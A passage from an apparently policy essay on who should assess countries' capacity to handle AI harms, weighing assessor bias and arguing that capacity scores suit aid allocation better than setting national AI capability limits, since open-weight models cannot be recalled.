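Every possible assessor has an incentive to bias the result. A government might overstate its defences to obtain a better model, or understate them to obtain more aid. Developers would sell more if every country scored well. Two of the framework's four designers contributed while working at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. This shows that people in the industry are already helping to write the tests, though it is no reason to dismiss their work.

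An international body would be more neutral, though perhaps not neutral enough. The Mail & Guardian opinion article *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (2026) argues that groups such as the OECD and the G7 write AI rules that favour their own strengths, while developing countries mostly watch. It also reports that only 32 countries host advanced, specialised data centres. If experts from those countries decided that the others were not ready for a model, many governments would suspect a commercial motive.

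Errors in a country's capacity score do less damage when the score is used to direct aid than when it is used to set a limit on AI capabilities. If an assessor overrates a country's preparedness, an aid programme will give it too little training and equipment, but a limit based on the score will let developers release a capability the country cannot handle. The aid programme can correct its mistake the next year, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. For harms that cross borders, this is a good reason to prefer one fixed limit for all countries, combined with aid, and to set that limit cautiously while the aid is still arriving.

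National scores would still be useful under that rule. Donors could use them to see where a response is slowest, and developers to decide which targets to watch most closely. The scores could also justify tighter safeguards against a local harm. Before a developer loosens a limit, it should have timed results from real incidents or unannounced drills, which the Australian trial did not include.
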